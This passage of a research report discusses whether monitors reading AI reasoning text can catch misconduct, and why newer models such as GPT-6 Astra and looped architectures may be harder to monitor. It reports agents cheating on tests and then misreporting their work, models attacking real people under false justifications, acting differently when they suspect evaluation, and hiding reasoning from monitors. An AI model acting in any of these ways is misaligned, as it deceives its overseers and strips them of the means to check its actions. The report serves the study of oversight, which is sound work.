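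The property ensures that some of the reasoning behind a hard task appears in the text, but that may not include the incriminating part. An agent might write out pages of honest analysis of how to reorganise the code and then pick the option that weakens security without ever giving its reason, because only the analysis had to be written out.

The protection that comes from a model's need to reason in text also depends on whether the worst harms require long reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues expect that many do, because a model can consider many strategies in parallel but has to develop and revise a particular one to carry it out. Complexity theory gives this some support, since shallow circuits cannot solve some planning problems under widely believed conjectures. Korbak and colleagues think long reasoning is likely to be necessary for risks such as sabotage that has to escape detection,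 but they treat the general question as open. They also expect some dangerous actions to need little reasoning, especially once companies routinely trust AI with high-stakes work. For example, an agent with permission to delete a database can do so without an elaborate plan.

The difference between easy and hard tasks may also explain why researchers disagree about how far to trust a chain of thought. Korbak argues that the case against it is overstated because many experiments use questions the model could answer without writing, so the text can fail to reflect how it reached the answer. He cites research that found chains of thought were more faithful on harder tasks. This is a fair defence of monitoring for complex schemes, but it doesn't help a company that is mainly worried about simple misconduct.

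### Why people can understand the tokens

The necessity argument does not require the text to be in English. The theorems of He and colleagues would also hold for a model that wrote in a private code, as long as later passes could use it.

Today's models reason in readable text because of pre-training. A model that learns to predict human writing has to use words roughly as people use them, since a model that took "disk full" to mean something else would predict the next words badly. Researchers call this tendency the natural language prior, and it covers patterns of reasoning as well as the meanings of words. The essay *The Specter Of Neuralese* notes that the training text includes people thinking aloud, trying an approach, noticing that it fails and starting again. When reinforcement learning begins, the model can already produce text like this, and the training rewards the kinds that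 lead to right answers.

This matters for monitors because they can understand an intermediate result without understanding how the model reached it. If a model's draft answer changes from 8 to 7, people can read both numbers without knowing why the answer changed. A chain of thought usually gives the reasons for such a change, because human writing does.

Reinforcement learning, by contrast, works against readable reasoning. A typical reward depends only on the final answer, so the chain of thought can reveal what a model keeps out of its answers. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, explains that OpenAI hid its first reasoning model's chain of thought from users mainly to preserve this benefit by avoiding pressure to make the text look good. But a reward based only on the answer also gives the model no incentive to keep its reasoning readable.

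In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) measure drift as the average divergence between the text that people would write in response to a prompt and the text that the model writes. They prove that training on example texts keeps drift below a fixed limit, while training on the correctness of answers sets no limit. This is because two chains of thought that lead to the same answer equally often earn the same reward, even if one is plain English and the other is nonsense to a human reader.

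The proof shows only that drift can happen. Sullivan and Koller found more drift under reinforcement learning than under training on examples when the task was new to the model. They argue that on familiar tasks, reinforcement learning mainly strengthens reasoning the model already learned from people. On new tasks the model has to find new behaviour, which may bring new uses of language. One small model they trained on school mathematics started to confuse the price of a dog with the price of grooming it. They also quote a passage of reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-5 that contains the line "Ear illusions."

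They also draw a stronger conclusion, that developers cannot limit drift without limiting performance. Their theorem supports only a weaker claim. Their measure counts any departure from what people would write as drift, so a model that is always certain of the right answer drifts without limit because people are sometimes wrong. A correct proof that no human would have found also counts as drift, even if every line is clear. Some practical evidence does suggest a trade-off. The developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early Chinese reasoning model that mixed English and Chinese, found that a penalty for mixing languages made the text more readable but the results worse. This evidence comes from one model and does not prove that good reasoning has to become unreadable.

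Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that, for now, pre-training shapes the chain of thought more than reinforcement learning does, but they warn that a large increase in reinforcement learning could change this. Developers could respond by rewarding readable text directly. Sheffield and colleagues think a small amount of this training might keep the text in English, but they are wary of it because a model that learns to write clean prose for a grader may stop writing out the reasoning it uses to reach its answer.

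## How much does written reasoning reveal, and is that changing?

By the end of 2025, researchers had good evidence that monitors catch more misconduct when they can read a model's chain of thought. A year later, they had evidence that newer models give those monitors less information. These models still write their reasoning in text and act through tool calls, so models can become harder to monitor even if they keep doing both.

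### What monitors could detect in 2025

The most thorough evidence from 2025 is *Monitoring Monitorability*, which Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI published that December. Its suite has 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. In each environment, an agent does a task, and then a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the agent did. The suite uses three methods to establish the right answer, which researchers need in order to score the monitor.

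In an intervention evaluation, researchers change one thing about the task, such as adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, and compare the agent's answers with and without it. If the answers shift, the hint must be responsible, and the monitor should be able to find signs of its influence. In a process evaluation, the agent works on a problem that has only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that requires a particular theorem. A correct answer shows that the agent used one of those solutions, and the monitor has to identify it. In an outcome-property evaluation, the result itself is evidence of what the agent did. For example, if an agent makes all the tests pass on an impossible coding task, it must have tampered with something. In one such run the agent wrote that its trick was "arguably cheating", while in another it wrote no such thing and told the user that it had implemented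 the fix.

Guan and colleagues score each combination of agent and monitor with g-mean², which is the true positive rate (the share of runs with misbehavior that the monitor flags) multiplied by the true negative rate (the share of runs without misbehavior that it doesn't flag). Suppose an agent misbehaves in 100 runs and doesn't in another 100. A monitor that flags 80 of the first group and 5 of the second scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. Flagging runs by coin flip would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and flagging every run would score 1 × 0 = 0.

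They chose this measure because models misbehave at different rates, and more familiar measures, such as accuracy, change with the rate. A monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate if only 1% of runs contain misconduct, but its g-mean² is zero. This makes g-mean² good for comparing models, though it can overstate how useful a monitor is in practice. A monitor that is right about 99% of bad runs and 99% of good ones scores 0.98. If a company's coding agent misbehaves in 100 of 10,000 sessions, that monitor will raise 99 correct alarms and 99 false ones, which an engineer will have to tell apart.

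In almost every setting, monitors that could read the agent's chain of thought did better than those that saw only its actions and final answers, and monitors that saw all three generally did best. When monitors reasoned for longer, their results also improved faster if they could read the agent's chain of thought.

But the benefit depended on how much the agent wrote. Guan and colleagues describe monitorability as "generally quite low" when the monitor has only actions or a short chain of thought. It was also very low in one environment that tests whether a monitor can detect sycophancy, which is when a model adjusts its answer to please the user.

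OpenAI also checked whether training was making its models harder to monitor. Across two of its large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose slightly at the start and then changed little. OpenAI also trained a family of models whose pre-training computation varied by a factor of about 100. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could roughly match the capability of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for the extra computation, and sometimes the small loss of capability, that comes with choosing the smaller model. It trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

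Asking the agent a follow-up question, such as whether it had done something "sketchy", also helped. Most of the useful information was in the reasoning the agent wrote before it replied, rather than in the reply itself.

### Why faithfulness and monitorability need separate evidence

None of these evaluations tests whether the chain of thought is faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Guan and colleagues argue that overseers usually don't need to know this. An incomplete account of the coding agent's reasoning can be enough for an engineer to learn whether the agent switched off a security check. And even a faithful chain of thought is no use to a monitor that can't follow it. Their example is an accurate chain of thought in French, read by a monitor that doesn't understand French.

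Much of the earlier worry about written reasoning came from tests of faithfulness. In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models hints and checked whether the models mentioned them. Exame reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. However, a hint can shape a model's written steps without being mentioned in them. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava found that, for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures.

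Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, looked for cases with evidence for one of these properties but not the other. They first had open reasoning models analyse code for security flaws. In one model, they suppressed a pattern of activations associated with identifying a flaw. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while suppressing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. This is some evidence, though not strong, that the written step of identifying a flaw corresponded to computation that affected the verdict.

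A jury of three OpenAI models then judged whether the analyses were correct. The jurors could see the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and a reference answer. For the same model, their exact accuracy was only 42%, while always giving the most common verdict would have scored 53%. They unanimously accepted one analysis that described an impossible memory error. This doesn't contradict the results from OpenAI's suite, because judging a technical argument is harder than noticing an admission of cheating. But a monitor that has to decide whether an agent's technical excuse is true has a task closer to the jury's.

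The opposite case involved factual questions with a hint that appealed to authority. A monitor correctly identified which answers had changed, but seven analyses failed to find a compact mechanism in the network responsible for the changes. The monitor worked even though nobody could show that the written reasoning was faithful. A simple rule that used only the final answers worked just as well, so it isn't clear that the reasoning contributed anything.

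In July 2026, during a UK AISI security evaluation, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked when, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A monitor reading this reasoning would learn what the model was doing, but would also see a false reason to excuse it.

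Sometimes the text contains nothing useful. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes UK AISI tests in which five leading models each did 475 runs. All five cheated, often without mentioning it in their chains of thought. Models control how much they write before each action, and some wrote almost nothing before cheating. Others discussed whether the action would be cheating, then took it anyway. The most capable models did not cheat the most, and UK AISI suspects that the rate depends more on how developers train a model than on its ability.

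### Less evidence in the text of GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reported a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier OpenAI models. The evaluation used an updated version of the 2025 suite, with GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, as the monitor. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had introduced one of the updates, a filter to make intervention results less sensitive to noise. Astra's scores are therefore best compared with Sol's in the same document rather than with the 2025 scores.

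Most of the gap arose because Astra writes less. At medium reasoning effort, its chains of thought were much shorter than Sol's, more often empty or nearly empty, and often missing the evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of the same length, the gap narrowed as the chains got longer, and in several environments it largely closed. Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but monitors that saw everything generally did worse with Astra.

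Length doesn't explain everything, because in two environments Astra remained harder to monitor even when it wrote at length. When researchers added something to the task that shifted Astra's answers, its reasoning contained what looked like independent grounds for the new answer. On the impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while Sol more openly described bypassing a constraint. OpenAI does not consider this proof that Astra was hiding anything, but the effect on monitoring is similar, because a workaround is harder to flag when it is described as routine work.

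UK AISI also read samples of Astra's raw reasoning before release. It found the reasoning more compressed than that of Astra's predecessors, with more unclear phrases. People could still generally understand the text, and the testers thought some of the odd phrases would make sense with more context. They had preliminary evidence that the reasoning may become less readable later in a long task. Outsiders usually see only a summary of the reasoning, and on long simulated security tasks up to 80% of the summaries were missing.

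These results all concern what Astra does write. OpenAI and UK AISI also measured what it can do without writing, and how well it can control what it writes:

| Measurement | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows instructions about its chain of thought, 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Follows instructions about its chain of thought (UK AISI) | – | 48% | 93% |
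| Mathematics time horizon without a chain of thought (UK AISI) | – | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

### What a 31-minute horizon means

To measure the time horizon, UK AISI has a model answer mathematics competition problems without any written working. Each problem's difficulty is the estimated time a strong student would need to solve it. The horizon is the difficulty at which the model succeeds half the time. Sol could solve about half of the problems that take a strong student 3.6 minutes, and Astra about half of those that take 30.9 minutes.

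The minutes measure how long the problems take people, while Astra answers almost at once. They also don't show that Astra could do other kinds of thinking that would take a person half an hour. Competition problems reward recognising standard tricks, and a model that has absorbed thousands of solutions may recognise many of them in a single pass. A plan to weaken a company's defences would probably depend more on details specific to that company and less on what the model could have learned in advance.

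UK AISI warns that contamination may have inflated Astra's figure. Competition problems circulate online with their solutions, so a model trained on some of them could recall the answers instead of working them out. Recalling a few answers to hard problems would be enough to raise the horizon. The risk is also greater for newer models, because the problems have had more time to enter their training data.

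Contamination probably doesn't explain the whole increase. The improvement also appeared in OpenAI's own tests, some of which required an immediate numerical answer, so the model could not have moved its reasoning into a tool call or a long reply. But OpenAI doesn't say how large the improvement was, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the roughly ninefold increase in the horizon would remain on new problems.

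If even half of the increase is real, it weakens the assurance that a model must write out hard reasoning. A developer could have argued that Sol would have to write out any plan as hard as a ten-minute competition problem, but the same argument would probably fail for Astra. Customers cannot switch Astra's reasoning off, and OpenAI has no plans to let them, but this doesn't restore the assurance because Astra can still write very little.

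### From low controllability to high

Chain-of-thought (CoT) controllability is a model's ability to follow instructions about the form or content of its reasoning. Low controllability helps monitoring, because a model that cannot keep a given word out of its reasoning when asked will probably also struggle to keep out evidence of misconduct.

In March 2026, AI models' poor control over their written reasoning looked fortunate. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced CoT-Control, more than 13,000 tasks that each pair a question from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain keywords. Of the 13 models tested, the frontier models complied in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. They usually understood the instruction and often noted in their reasoning that they were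 failing to follow it, but continued to fail.

Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, while longer reasoning and reinforcement learning both reduced it. When researchers trained OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, on mathematics, its controllability fell by more than a factor of ten. This suggested that developers' growing use of reinforcement learning would make reasoning harder to manipulate, which would be good news. But OpenAI said it didn't know why controllability was low or whether it would stay low, and it recommended the test as an early warning.

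The warning came six months later. Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time in chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI compared chains of similar length because short ones are easier to control, so a model that wrote less would otherwise seem to have become better at controlling its reasoning. The increase appeared on all three question sets and for all eight kinds of instruction. UK AISI's test gave higher figures for Sol and Astra, and also found that control weakened considerably over longer stretches of reasoning.

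Two examples in the system card illustrate the new ability. In the first, Astra was asked to alternate capital and small letters while solving a physics problem. It did so throughout and got the right answer, and a monitor could still read every step of the calculation. In the second, a user asked a history question and told Astra to think about anything else. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. A monitor would learn nothing from that chain of thought, but the question needed only a remembered fact, which a model can retrieve in one forward pass, so the example doesn't show that Astra can hide a long calculation. In adversarial tests, Astra was better than Sol at avoiding detection when told to, but OpenAI found no sign that it could conceal long reasoning inside ordinary-looking text.

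The March study and the Astra results also differ on the effect of reinforcement learning. In Astra, controllability rose during reinforcement learning, which OpenAI says it had not seen in earlier models. The difference may come from what the training rewards. A small model trained only on mathematics gets no reward for following instructions about style, and may stop following them. A frontier model trains on many kinds of tasks, many of which reward following detailed instructions, and that skill could spread to the chain of thought. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. Whatever the cause, the OLMo result does not hold for all models, and it should not reassure anyone about large ones.

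### Is it only Astra?

A single model can be an exception, but two studies from late 2026 help determine whether others show the same changes.

In November, OpenAI published a study that followed monitorability through a model's development, including pre-training, architecture, reinforcement learning and the use of data generated by other models. According to the Russian business outlet Инк, the models ranged from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. The researchers tracked two proxies for monitorability at each stage, no-CoT capability and CoT controllability. They chose these because monitoring can fail if a model doesn't need to write its reasoning down or can choose what the text reveals.

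Better pre-training and some architectural changes raised the first proxy, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data could raise the second. This differed markedly from OpenAI's position eleven months earlier, when it had found no meaningful harm from reinforcement learning but warned that much larger runs might be different.

The proxies are imperfect, as OpenAI says, because a model may be able to control its reasoning and never use the ability to mislead anyone. Инк reports that in some of the tests, models with more control over their text were no more successful at getting past monitors. The proxies still offer an early indication because they measure what a model could do, so a developer can track them even if the model hardly ever misbehaves.

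UK AISI's December report, by Taylor and colleagues, covers models from several developers. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives a horizon without written reasoning of about 40 minutes for Astra and at most about 6 minutes for any model tested earlier. Both figures are higher than the system card's, but the increase is similar, at nearly sevenfold.

When UK AISI explicitly told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning, recent models were also better at this than earlier ones. They still had difficulty doing it consistently when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. UK AISI has no figures for how often models do anything similar in ordinary use.

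Some models also seemed aware that they were being observed. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. If a model behaves well only because it expects someone to read its reasoning, a clean chain of thought from a test is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

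Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both acknowledged that their latest models are less monitorable than the ones before. The largest single drop came with Astra, and the trend would look much gentler without it. According to 凤凰网科技, UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misconduct is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

### The dispute over causes

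Researchers broadly agree that monitorability has fallen. They disagree about why, and the answer affects what developers can do about it.

The most discouraging possibility is that the decline comes with general capability. The main evidence concerns perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Over a passage of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)).

The better a model predicts text, the lower its perplexity. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight, for example, has a perplexity of 8. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the pseudonymous writer draganover (2026) gathers evidence that models with lower perplexity after pre-training can consistently do more without a chain of thought. OpenAI's November study found the same relationship.

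Models might learn to reason internally because human writing often gives conclusions without the working behind them. Suppose a training text includes the sentence "The shop sold 17 boxes at £24 each and took £408." To predict "408" with confidence, a model has to do the multiplication within a single forward pass, because the text doesn't show it. As a model gets better at predicting such conclusions, it learns to do more of the working internally.

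If capability is the main cause, developers cannot reverse the decline without giving up some progress. Each new model would need to write out fewer of its plans, and developers would have to take new measurements before applying one model's safety case to the next. One of the few remedies left would be to accept the monitorability tax, either by running a smaller model for longer or by setting a large one to a higher reasoning effort, since Astra is easier to monitor when it writes more. Both options would delay the decline, but many customers might not want to pay the added cost.

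But capability in this sense explains no-CoT performance better than it explains controllability. A model can predict text well without following instructions about its own reasoning. OpenAI reports that the two abilities rose together in Astra, but the company changed several things at once, which could explain both increases.

Controllability increased during Astra's reinforcement learning, so training is the more natural explanation for it. That would be better news, because developers choose what to reward and which data to use. OpenAI is investigating whether it can reverse the increase in future models.

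Some evidence suggests that further training can repair a damaged chain of thought. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes added training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. This increases the mutual information between the two, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The method needs no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. It improved monitorability in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become less monitorable through other training, such as training that compressed it. Whether it would work on a frontier model is unknown. Text that predicts a model's answer well may also leave out the reason the model chose that answer.

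A narrower version of the training explanation is that graders put pressure on the chain of thought itself by rewarding it for looking good. Guan and colleagues deliberately trained simple models this way to check that their evaluations would detect the damage, and the evaluations did. OpenAI also accidentally let graders see the chains of thought of some earlier models during reinforcement learning. The company investigated and concluded that the effect was probably small. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found the evidence fairly convincing. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

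OpenAI is "fairly confident" that there was no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra. The monitorability results support this. A model that had learned to disguise its reasoning should remain hard to monitor however much it writes, but most of Astra's deficit shrinks in longer chains of thought. The two environments where the deficit persists and Astra's tendency to use euphemisms are harder to explain.

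Indirect pressure is harder to rule out. In 2025, OpenAI listed several forms of it, including limits on reasoning length and the risk that a model learns to avoid lines of thought that tend to end in low rewards, even if no grader reads them. Pressure of either kind would be the worst cause for a company that relies on monitoring, because the monitor would raise fewer alarms and the company might conclude that its agent had improved. Developers can largely prevent both kinds by keeping graders away from the chain of thought and not penalizing its length, although they would have to accept higher computing costs.

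Architecture is the most contested explanation, given unconfirmed reports that Astra runs some layers more than once per token. draganover argues that such designs add to the effect of lower perplexity, and OpenAI's November study is consistent with this. But OpenAI writes in the system card that it is "quite confident" that architecture is not what makes Astra different.

These claims conflict less than they seem to. The system card's statement is only about controllability, so architecture may still have helped Astra solve half-hour problems without writing, where extra computation per token should help most. Architecture could therefore explain much of the jump in no-CoT capability, while training explains the jump in controllability. The published evidence fits this reading better than any single-cause explanation, but it cannot settle the matter. Separating the effects would require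 comparing models that differ in architecture but match in perplexity and training, and only the developers can do that at the frontier.

If architecture does matter, developers have a clearer choice than they do with capability in general, because they can reject a particular design even if it performs well. But they would be making that choice while competing with one another, and customers and governments cannot tell from the outside which design a company has used. A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research (2026) therefore asked companies to report regularly on how much latent reasoning their architectures allow, and to have outsiders verify the reports.

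## What would latent reasoning and new architectures break?

The damage a new design would do to oversight depends largely on how many steps of a calculation can run in sequence before the model has to write some of it as text. Opaque serial depth measures this precisely, but counting layers is easier to follow. If a standard transformer with 60 layers writes 1,000 tokens while solving a problem, the calculation can pass through 60,000 layers in sequence, but a readable token appears after every 60. The designs below increase the number of layers between readable tokens.

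| Design | What the model can pass on without writing it | Longest unreadable stretch, in layers | Assumption that weakens first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Results from lower layers to higher ones | 60 | – |
| Recurrent depth, 20 of the layers run twice | Results from the end of the loop to its start | 80 | Hard tasks require the text |
| Recurrent depth, 20 of the layers run eight times | Results from the end of the loop to its start | 200 | Hard tasks require the text |
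| Recurrent network | A running state, from one token to the next | About 1,060 | Hard tasks require the text |
| Text diffusion, 48 revisions | Rough drafts of a whole passage | 60 if people can read the drafts, 2,880 if not | Text means what it says |
| Continuous latent chain of thought, 1,000 steps | The activations that would have become a token | 60,000 | Reasoning is in text |
| Memory stored as activations | Results from earlier sessions | No fixed limit | Hard tasks require the text |
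| Agents exchanging activations | Results from other agents | No fixed limit | Agents' messages are readable |

### Recurrent depth

A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, runs some of its layers several times before it produces each token. The output of the last looped layer goes back into the first looped layer, and the weights are the same each time. For example, if 40 layers run once and 20 layers run r times, each token passes through 40 + 20r layers, which is 80 for r = 2 and 200 for r = 8.

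Several small open models work this way. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs all 22 of its layers twice, so each token passes through 44 layers. Ouro-2.6B runs 48 layers four times, for a total of 192. Huginn, a research model, loops four layers between two initial and two final ones, so at 64 loops each token passes through 260.

Looping lets a developer get the depth of a larger model while storing fewer weights, but the model still has to do the computation on every pass. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…*, mentions studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Raschka describes a stricter comparison from September 2026 that held computation per token, total weights and memory roughly equal. In that comparison, looping saved an estimated 6.8% to 18% of training computation. Raschka also cites experiments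 in which looping improved multi-step mathematics but did not help a model store more facts.

A looped model can produce a chain of thought as long as any other model's. It loops while computing each token, then writes that token and starts on the next. Kahn is therefore mistaken in writing that the final answer is a looped model's only output in natural language.

A monitor would still have text to read, but text with no sign of a harmful plan would be weaker evidence that the model had none. If a coding agent can run a calculation through 200 layers instead of 60, a plan can be about three times as long before any of it has to appear in the chain of thought. Control protocols would also provide less assurance, because their estimates of possible harm assume a limit on what the model can plan unseen. The permission system and the engineer who reviews commands would be unaffected, unless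 the model used the extra unseen computation to choose its actions more cleverly.

### Are looped models harder to monitor?

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, October 2026) tested this directly using Ouro. Zhu, Wang and colleagues introduced Ouro in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) as a way to build reasoning into pre-training instead of leaving it to written text. Ouro normally uses four loops but can run with more. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang ran two versions, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights, at four, six and eight loops. Each version's weights stayed the same, so only the number of loops changed.

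The study used eight kinds of task. In five, the question included the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three, it included a condition that the model should take into account. A second model then read the chain of thought and judged whether it acknowledged relying on the added information.

The score adjusts for questions that the model would have answered correctly anyway. Suppose the model gets a question right 80% of the time with the hint and 40% without it. At least half of its correct answers with the hint are then due to the hint. If the monitor finds an acknowledgement of the hint in 30% of those correct answers, the score is 0.30 / 0.50 = 60%. The maximum score is 100%.

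Scores fell clearly on three of the eight tasks, and only when the prompt also told the model to conceal the hint's influence. In one version of this test, going from four loops to eight lowered the smaller model's score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. Scores on the other five tasks changed little.

With more loops, the model seemed to use the hint differently. In one logic puzzle, the hint was the user's guess. The four-loop version mentioned the guess 22 times and treated it as the target. The six-loop version mentioned it six times, as a check on its own work, and the eight-loop version gave the same answer without mentioning the guess. The extra loops did not make the text consistently shorter or the answers worse, and changes in length and accuracy were not significantly correlated with the fall in scores.

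Wang and colleagues also compared Nanbeige4.2-3B with six non-looped models of similar size or depth. With no instruction to conceal, Nanbeige averaged 81%, and the others averaged between 67% and 77%. The models differ in training as well as design, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of looping, but it does show that a looped model can be as easy to monitor as its peers.

The Ouro result is the better controlled of the two, and it suggests that extra depth mostly affects what a model can leave out when it has a reason to. But eight loops is twice Ouro's normal setting, and a model trained for eight might behave differently. Both model families are also too weak for the agent and coding tasks that matter most to overseers. The study therefore offers some support for the worry about depth, but it doesn't show that looping alone makes a model unmonitorable.

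### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Recurrent depth became publicly controversial at the start of September 2026, when the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used it in GPT-6 Astra, which was days from release. According to Kahn, the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler wrote that, if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out what happened in the Hugging Face attack. Several experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies, which might copy the technique and take it further.

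OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, answered within hours that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting weaker, but for reasons that did not depend on architecture. In an essay a few days later, he named three: models are getting better at reasoning without text, they are getting better at controlling their reasoning text, and they now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems. OpenAI has also measured the first two. The third makes it harder to keep training pressure away from the reasoning, because developers have to supervise many of those messages.

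OpenAI has not confirmed that Astra loops any layers, and Raschka notes that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers.

If the statement is accurate, OpenAI could have reached Astra's depth through ordinary growth, without any loops. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, three and a half years earlier, and at the growth rate that Sheffield and colleagues estimate for standard transformers, depth doubles in about that time.

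This supports the view that looping resembles adding layers. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an essay written just before Astra's release, argues that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that runs once, and may be slightly easier, because reusing weights restricts what the model can compute. Raschka adds that more capable models tend to write less. GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol for similar results, and Raschka doubts that many people consider Sol much less interpretable for that reason. Greater capability may well explain why the text gets shorter, but the monitor still has less to read.

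Small increases in depth can matter too. The essay cites research on open models in which 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of task a model could do without writing out its reasoning. By that rule, running 20 of a model's 60 layers twice would be enough to double task length, since the model would then have an effective depth of 80 layers, or 1.33 times the original. According to the essay, however, the experiments had several confounders, and repeated layers probably help less than new ones.

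Researchers have not agreed on how much hidden depth is too much. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, once proposed treating a model as still relying mainly on text if it does fewer than 100,000 serial operations between readable steps. GPT-3's forward pass takes about 400, so it could have looped about 250 times before reaching the limit. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, thought this was a bad threshold and apparently had hundreds of layers in mind. On Irving's view, the 60-layer model with eight loops would be a concern.

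On a more worrying view, Astra opens a path to fully latent reasoning. A developer cannot add layers to an ordinary model after training, and a deeper model takes longer to train. The number of loops is easier to change. Huginn rarely ran 64 loops during training but could use 64 effectively afterwards. A company could therefore train a model with few loops, promise to keep the number low, and raise it when a competitor releases a better model.

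So far, larger looped models have used fewer loops. The essay's literature survey, which Anthropic's model Fable compiled, lists an average of 32 loops in Huginn's training, four in Ouro and two in Loopie, the largest at 20 billion weights. Nanbeige's developers stopped at two because a third pass added little and made training slower and less stable. Wang and colleagues found that doubling Ouro's loops raised its average accuracy by only 0.5 to 3.2 percentage points. A rapid move to hundreds of loops therefore looks unlikely for now, although these are all small models and nobody has published the same comparison for frontier models.

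The way some looped models save memory also gives a technical reason to ask what Pachocki's figure measures. A transformer saves attention data for each token in a cache, and later tokens read that data at the same layer, so results can't pass back down to lower layers. A looped model normally needs separate cache entries for every loop, but some designs share entries between loops to save memory. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* (Baert, 2026) describes a model that loops ten times but has room for only five entries. Its sixth loop overwrites what the first loop saved, so the next token begins by reading a result from late in the previous token's calculation.

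Each token can then extend the hidden calculation by roughly five loops. A 1,000-token text could carry thousands of loops of unbroken reasoning, regardless of the text's content. A limit on loops per token would not prevent this. Pachocki did not specify whether the factor of two applied to one token or a whole answer.

Baert also gave models long strings of simple arithmetic to solve without writing out the steps. Astra managed strings about four times as long as Sol could, and about three times as long after Baert changed the problems to rule out shortcuts. This is a large jump for a model with little extra depth, but better training could also have caused it. The result isn't evidence that Astra shares its cache in this way, and the Nanbeige team found that sharing entries between passes made its model worse.

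### Recurrent networks

Each layer of a recurrent network keeps a running state, which it updates and passes to the same layer at the next token. This lets the model carry a calculation forward while it writes about something else. But each state stays in its own layer, so a result in layer 40 still cannot return to layer 10. In a 60-layer model, the longest path over 1,000 tokens therefore has at most 1,060 steps, one for each layer and one for each token.

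Brown-Cohen and colleagues write this as O((L + T) log D), where L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the number of activations per token. T appears outside the logarithm, unlike in the expression for a transformer. An agent that produces 100,000 tokens in a day could therefore have a hidden path of about 100,000 steps, so a safety case that relies on the model having to write things down would get weaker the longer the agent runs.

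Some modern designs look recurrent but are much shallower than that suggests. Adding 1,000 numbers one after another takes 999 steps, but adding pairs in parallel takes only ten. Mamba and DeltaNets, two alternatives to standard attention, allow a similar rearrangement, so Sheffield and colleagues count them as only moderately deeper than transformers. Kimi-K3, a large open model, uses a form of DeltaNet. Sheffield and colleagues find its extra depth somewhat concerning, but probably less so than the same depth from stacked layers. A ban on "recurrence" would prohibit such models but allow a standard transformer of any depth.

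### Text diffusion

Diffusion models write text by revising it. DiffusionGemma, from Google DeepMind, starts with a block of random tokens and revises it up to 48 times. In each revision, it predicts the token at every position at once, keeps the predictions it is confident about and replaces the rest with random tokens. When the block is finished, the model adds it to the text and begins another.

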